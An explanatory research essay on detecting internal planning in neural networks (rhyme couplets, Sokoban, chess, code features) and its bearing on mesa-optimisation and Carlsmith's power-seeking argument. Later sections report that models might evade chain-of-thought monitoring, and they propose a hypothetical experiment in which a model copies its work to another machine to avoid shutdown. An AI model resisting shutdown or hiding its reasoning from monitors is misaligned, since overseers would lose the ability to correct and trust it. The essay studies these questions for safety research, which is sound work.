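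A positive result also needs a check that disrupting the activations in any way wouldn't have the same effect. *Where's the Plan?* replaced the activations at the last word of a poem's first line with those from a poem with a different rhyme. For the pair of lines ending in "fright" and "fear", this produced the other poem's rhyme in up to 96% of samples in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B. In separate tests, the paper replaced the activations with zeros and with activations from a sentence about the weather. Neither produced the other poem's rhyme more than occasionally at any layer.

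### Plans that a feature dictionary misses

A feature dictionary is the set of features that a transcoder or sparse autoencoder has learned. Researchers can miss a plan because the dictionary lacks a feature for it, or because they search the dictionary in the wrong way. For example, Jacopin's search for features that promote rhyming words could miss a feature that represents "rabbit" as a goal for the end of the line but mainly promotes words that lead up to it, such as "like".

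To narrow this gap, he also examined every feature active at the line breaks and counted how many pointed towards the coming rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B the share was 0.00%, compared with 0.28% at ordinary mid-line tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B it was 1.02%, compared with 2.06%. None of his seven combinations had a clearly higher share at the line break. But he still judged each feature by the words it promotes, so this count would also have missed a plan in another form.

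A dictionary can also give false evidence of planning. Jacopin's earlier code read the activations from the wrong point in the layer, and three rhyme features seemed active at the last token. At the correct point, all three were exactly zero. He found the mistake by checking whether the dictionary could reconstruct the layer's output, which it could do only from the right activations.

The measured effect depends heavily on which feature is injected. In Qwen3 0.6B, one feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, while another that matched the word more closely raised it 33,860-fold, though still to less than 1%. A study that tests a single handpicked feature could therefore report a very small or very large effect. Jacopin also ran his procedure on copies of Gemma with random or shuffled weights. The largest increase in these copies was 99-fold, compared with about ten million-fold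 in the trained model, so the procedure alone does not explain the larger effect.

### Criteria that a program can mostly check

Nainani and colleagues wrote down criteria for planning in language models and built a partly automatic procedure to apply them. Suppose a model is choosing the token y_n and will later write y_m. A feature f, at layer l and an earlier token t, counts as a planning feature for y_m if it meets two conditions:

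- *Future-token encoding*: y_m is among the K tokens that the feature's output direction, W_l[f], promotes most.
- *Precursor influence*: if the experimenter subtracts a multiple of this direction from the activations at token t, h′ = h − α·W_l[f], and lets the model write on, then y_n changes, at least one token between y_n and y_m changes, and y_m disappears from the text.

A feature that meets only the first condition and affects the text only just before y_m indicates improvisation. The researchers label a case "can't say" if y_m already appears in the prompt or if the altered text becomes nonsense, and they leave these cases out of their counts.

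Testing every feature would take far too long. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives about 42 million combinations (the paper gives 4.2 million, apparently a slip). For each token the model writes, the researchers first look for a small set of features that recovers at least 60% of the prediction when all others are set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000. They keep the features that promote a token the model later wrote, group those with the same layer, position and target, and subtract each group as a whole. If a group passes, they work backward through the text to find the earliest point where the plan matters.

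The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions before "habit". Some features responded to sounds such as "et", and others to the compulsion in "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last token. This agrees with Jacopin's patching results for the base version.

Nainani and colleagues took 60 basic Python exercises that the model solved. They labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one exercise, the model must sort a list of pairs by their second element, so it has to write the index "1" near the end of the line. Features for "1" already affect the model's choice when it writes a comma eight tokens earlier. When the researchers subtracted these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1"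 never appeared. This is a good example of look-ahead because the comma makes sense only if something follows it.

Another label looks like a false positive. The exercise is to compute the n-th tetrahedral number, n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and the procedure traces a plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. Judging by its position, "find" belongs to the opening phrase "Write a function to find". Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at that word cannot depend on which number the exercise specifies. Subtracting the features did make the model write a wrong formula, but the features at "find" cannot be a plan for the right one. Features at later positions may still belong to a real plan.

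The untuned base model solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. On the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that leads to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign produced the correct answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists. However, the planning exercises may have been harder, and the sample was 24 exercises, all chosen because the tuned model solved them.

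The criteria can also miss real plans. A model might plan "rabbit" in advance but, if it lost that plan, still choose "rabbit" at the end of the line because it fits the rhyme and the mention of a carrot. The word would still appear, so the feature representing the plan would fail the criteria.

### Knowing what to look for

These tests are hard to use more widely mainly because the researchers who succeeded with them knew roughly what a plan would look like. Jenner and colleagues took the third move from the puzzle's solution, Bush and colleagues guessed that a Sokoban agent would represent pushes square by square, and the poetry researchers knew that the last word had to rhyme. When Bush and colleagues tried their map of movements on Mini PacMan, it worked poorly. Nobody has a comparable idea of what to look for in a model negotiating a contract or reorganising a large program. Even in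 chess, a player may aim to trade queens and win the ending without any particular square in mind, and a probe for squares would not detect that plan.

Nainani and colleagues partly solve this problem. Their procedure works at any distance and needs no task-specific probe, but it needs the finished text to supply the later tokens to look for. To detect planning while a model is still writing, they suggest treating features that promote words absent from the input as candidates. They have not built such a detector, and it would presumably raise many false alarms, because a model also has such features when it is about to write a new word.

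Two of the methods Anthropic tried on its newer Claude models need even less advance knowledge. The Jacobian lens has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, so it can reveal a word that nobody thought to look for. The other method uses networks that describe activations in ordinary language, which can express more than single words but also invent details. Either method can suggest what a model may be planning, but researchers then have to test the suggestion with an intervention.

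A broad search also makes chance findings more likely. Among 25,000 features, some will pass a loose test by accident, especially since many features respond to several unrelated things. Nainani and colleagues found features that met both conditions even though only one of the ten words they promoted most was related to the task. Running the same search on random features and fixing the criteria in advance, as Jacopin did for his main tests, would show how many chance passes to expect.

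### Frontier models and their written plans

The tests that need the least compute can be run on the largest models, but they require the most precise hypothesis. *Where's the Plan?* needed only 100 sampled lines for each patching measurement, even on its largest model. A feature dictionary takes much more compute, but it can reveal concepts that nobody expected. Only the developer can run tests that read or change activations in models whose weights are secret, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

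The plans these tests have found in language models are also short, at most a line of verse or a few tokens of code. On long tasks, current models mostly write their plans out as reasoning text. Anyone with access to that text can read the plan without a probe, but showing that the model follows it still requires an intervention, such as editing the text and checking whether the model's actions change.

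This works only as long as the text reflects what the model is doing. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that models of this class could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests that instruct the model to do so. OpenAI has seen no sign that these models hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

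Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the written reasoning of OpenAI's models to become harder to monitor as the models improve. They found that models reason better without writing anything down when they predict text better or have certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can also give models more control over what their written reasoning contains.

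One such design is the looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses this design, and that some safety experts fear other companies will take it further, until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Looping resembles the extra ticks of the Sokoban agent. Researchers could decode that agent's plan after every tick because they had guessed that the plan would be a map of the board.

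## Internal planning, learned goals and arguments about power-seeking AI

In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues say they wanted to find a network that plans because of a "classic threat model" in which an AI ruthlessly optimises towards a goal. Because training produced the AI, that goal may differ from the one its developers trained it on. This threat involves both planning and a goal, and the experiments on chess, Sokoban and rhyme mostly concern the planning.

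### Searching, and having an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this worry. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through possible weights for those that do well on the *base objective*, such as the reward in a game. If the trained network also searches, it is a *mesa-optimiser* (from the Greek for "below"), and the criterion it selects by is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to work during training.

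Behaviour alone cannot show that a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do this.

Under this definition, a network must search, and the objective guiding its search must be its own. A car's navigation program searches, but only for routes to a destination the driver supplies. Whether the network's objective matches the one it was trained on is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

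Hubinger treats the first two claims as closely linked. He said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once a model searches a large space of options, the criterion it selects by "has become an objective of sorts". The 2019 paper is more cautious, saying in a footnote that the real worry is a system pushing in some coherent but unsafe direction, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A network could search by a criterion such as "take whichever route connects first", which is a very minimal goal.

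### When training should produce a searcher

Hubinger and colleagues also offered a simple model of when training would favour search. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each requiring its own way of acting. Training can apply a total amount P of selection. It spends f(x) of this on building a network that can do an amount x of searching by itself, and divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then benefits from

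(P − f(x))/N + x

and training should favour the x that makes this largest. In the simplest case, every unit of search ability costs k units of training, so f(x) = kx. Each extra unit of x then changes the total by 1 − k/N, so search pays once the environment has more than k kinds of situation. With fewer, training does better to tune a rule for each. The researchers call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and one of them plainly fails in Sokoban, where different levels call for many of the same skills.

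Still, the Sokoban agent fits the general prediction well. It trained on 900,000 levels and has a memory that lasts from step to step, which Hubinger and colleagues also expected to favour search. They were less accurate about timing, because they thought mesa-optimisers would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. The agent's design dates from that year, and it has only about 1.3 million weights.

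They also guessed that a network trained to play chess well without a search program would have to learn something like a tree search. Leela's policy network plays very well, but the evidence so far shows it looking ahead along one line and perhaps comparing two, which is far less than a tree search.

### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work "answers, in the affirmative," the question of whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. Their argument is that the Sokoban agent has an internal planning process and a learned value function, and that what it values differs from the reward it was trained on. The word "agentic" excludes an earlier candidate, transformers that fit a regression to the examples in their input, which arguably optimise something but do not act in an environment.

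The planning process is the best supported of these. The weights show how the network extends routes, abandons blocked ones and chooses between competing ones. The researchers list four parts of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model, a rule for what to explore next and a value function. The agent lacks a proper representation of states, because it handles each box separately and never represents a whole future board. But Hubinger and colleagues allow search over plans of any kind, so this does not disqualify the agent.

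The case for a value function is weaker. In a chess engine, a programmer can replace the function that scores positions and keep the rest of the search. For example, reversing the sign of the score would make the engine play to lose. The Sokoban agent has no separate scoring function. The activations that represent a route are also its score, and the kernels that extend routes also spread the score along them. Part of the score is an accident of training, and that part decided the choice between two equally good routes. Editing the channels that mark targets would presumably send boxes to other squares, but so would moving the targets on the board. The rule that boxes belong on targets is spread over many weights, and whether that counts as an explicitly represented objective depends on how one reads the definition.

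Jenner had raised this issue about Leela in 2024, in the announcement of his and his colleagues' chess results. He wrote that the usual safety reasons for studying learned search apply to networks with a compact representation of their objective, a "goal slot" whose contents one could swap while the search kept running. He thought it quite unlikely that Leela has one. A network could use search built on chess-specific heuristics without representing the aim of winning anywhere. Partly for this reason, he called the findings "only mildly useful for AI safety".

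The line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplets may be the closest thing to a goal slot in the experiments. When researchers replaced the planned ending there with a different one, the model wrote a line towards the new ending. That goal lasts for only one line, though, and the model showed little sign of judging candidate endings by their consequences. The Sokoban agent does judge its candidate plans this way, but its purpose is fixed in its weights.

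The last premise is that the agent's value differs from its training reward. The path activations ignore the penalty for each step and favour whichever route connects first. In one case, with both routes partly written into its memory, the agent chose a route of 13 squares over one of 7. At 0.1 points a step, the six extra squares would lose it at least 0.6 points. This is small compared with the 10 points for completing the level, and the researchers call the discrepancy benign.

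This shows a difference in mechanism, but it is weak evidence of a different goal. Many chess programs count pieces, although the rules reward only checkmate. We would normally call this a rough estimate of who is winning, not a separate goal. Connecting a route quickly may likewise be a rough estimate of reward. The network may also track route length elsewhere, since Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that its other output, which predicts future reward, counts the active squares in the path channels.

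A better test would leave the agent's memory unedited. The kernels that continue a route in a straight line are much stronger than those that turn a corner, so a long straight route might connect before a shorter one with many bends. If the agent reliably took the longer route in such levels, even with extra thinking time, ordinary play would show that its criterion differs from the reward, as in the maze with blue doors.

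The Sokoban agent is a good example of a network that learned to search, and it is a mesa-optimiser if an objective can be implicit in the weights. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that "optimiser" had no general and precise definition, and the Sokoban result does not supply one. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes its own smaller network as "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze, but argues that its range of possible goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable systems.

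### Planning as a premise about risk

Some arguments that advanced AI would seek power need planning as a premise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks one such argument into six steps, from the claim that relevant systems will become feasible by 2070 to the claim that some of them will permanently disempower humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe. He put the probability of the whole chain at about 5%, and raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as research, strategy, hacking and persuasion. They also have two further properties:

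- *agentic planning*: they use a model of the world to work out plans that serve their objectives, and then carry those plans out;
- *strategic awareness*: the model is accurate enough to show what acquiring power over people and the world around them, and holding on to it, would lead to.

A system trying to finish almost any large task will do better if it has more computing power and nobody switches it off halfway. If it plans, and its model of the world covers these facts, it has a reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown. This argument doesn't apply to a system that doesn't plan, though such a system might still seek power for other reasons, for instance by repeating behaviour that training had rewarded.

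Carlsmith sets a looser standard for planning than Hubinger and colleagues do. A system meets it if it comes close enough to choosing actions by their modelled outcomes that we can predict its behaviour on that basis. It does not need an explicit objective function, or objectives that are simple, long-term or constant. Carlsmith also doubts that "heuristics" and planning are always clearly distinct, since all complex thought consists of many simple steps. By this standard, DeepMind's AlphaGo and MuZero count as agentic planners, but a thermostat does not. The Sokoban agent probably counts too, so the dispute over whether it has an explicit objective matters much less here.

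To judge whether a system has strategic awareness, Carlsmith suggests asking whether its model of the world would let it predict, as reliably as a person could, the effects of getting more computing power or of trying to prevent its own shutdown. AlphaGo fails this test because its model covers only the Go board. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which builds on Carlsmith's argument, pairs strategic awareness with the related idea of *situational awareness*, a system's awareness that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use.

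### What each side can take from the experiments

People who find the argument convincing can point out that ordinary training produced planning that nobody programmed. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect agentic planners: they would be useful, training them may be the easiest way to get useful systems, and planning may arise as a by-product of sophistication. The Sokoban agent supports the third reason. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search algorithm, and rewarded it only for results, yet it learned to build and discard routes. Four more training runs from different starting weights produced the same kinds of channels and kernels, so the result was not specific to one run.

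The claim that nobody asked for planning needs some qualification. Sokoban heavily penalizes a lack of foresight, and Guez and colleagues, who were investigating whether such networks would plan, gave the agent a memory shaped like the board and several rounds of computation per move. Leela is a weaker example of unrequested planning, since its policy network was trained to reproduce the results of a search. Language models are the most relevant case because they learn mainly from predicting text. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that predicting people, who often plan, might encourage a network to plan. But the evidence from rhymes shows planning over one line in some models and little planning in others.

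Sceptics can reply that all this planning is narrow. The Sokoban agent's routes fade after 10 to 15 squares on large boards, and Leela's signal is faint by the seventh move. Neither network's skill carries over to anything outside its game. No plan that researchers have decoded represents the system itself as something people could switch off, copy or give more resources. The Sokoban network still plans routes from boxes to targets when researchers remove the agent from the board. Its planning is a procedure for connecting squares, and larger boards would not give it an understanding of the world.

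That reply is fair as a description of these networks, but it supports only a limited conclusion. A Sokoban board contains no people and no off switch, so a network trained on it could not have learned to represent them. Its lack of strategic awareness is not evidence about models trained on a large share of what people have written. Carlsmith's premise also does not require the planning to happen inside a single forward pass, because he allows an agentic planner to consist of many interacting parts that do not plan individually. A language model that writes out its plan, carries it out with other software and revises it could therefore satisfy the premise even if its activations never represented anything beyond the next word. Limits on latent planning matter more for whether people can oversee such a system by reading what it writes.

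### A finding that would bear on the disputed premise

Carlsmith adds that a language model with a sophisticated understanding of power would still not count as strategically aware unless it used that understanding in making its plans. The distinction resembles the one between probing, which finds information in a model's activations, and patching, which tests whether the model uses it. A probe that found information about shutdown would therefore be weak evidence of strategic awareness, since a model that has read a great deal about computers would also represent shutdown when summarising a manual.

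A more direct experiment could give a model a long task and include, in a file it has to read, a notice that an operator will shut it down before it finishes. If the model then copied its work to another machine, researchers could look for activations that represent the coming shutdown and replace them with activations from a run in which the notice concerns an unrelated computer. If the copying stopped, the model's action would depend on a representation of its own future situation, which is the kind of look-ahead the argument requires. The couplet experiments already show how to do the replacement when researchers know which activations to target.

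The experiment would also have to show why the model acts. It might be following a habit, or continuing a story in which machines resist being switched off. The argument about power predicts that the model avoids shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from reaching its objective. To test this, researchers could change the case so that another program will finish the task anyway, or so that the deadline comes before the shutdown. A planner with only that objective should then stop copying its work, while a habit would probably continue. Stronger evidence would be that the model represented both finishing and being stopped, and that making one of them look worse changed its choice, which would show that it was comparing the two.

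If a capable model answered Carlsmith's questions correctly, but interventions on the relevant representations never changed its actions across many long tasks, this would be evidence against strategic awareness in his sense, at least for the representations the researchers had found. If the model plans in writing, they would also have to edit the written plan and check whether its actions changed to match, because the relevant representation might be in the text.
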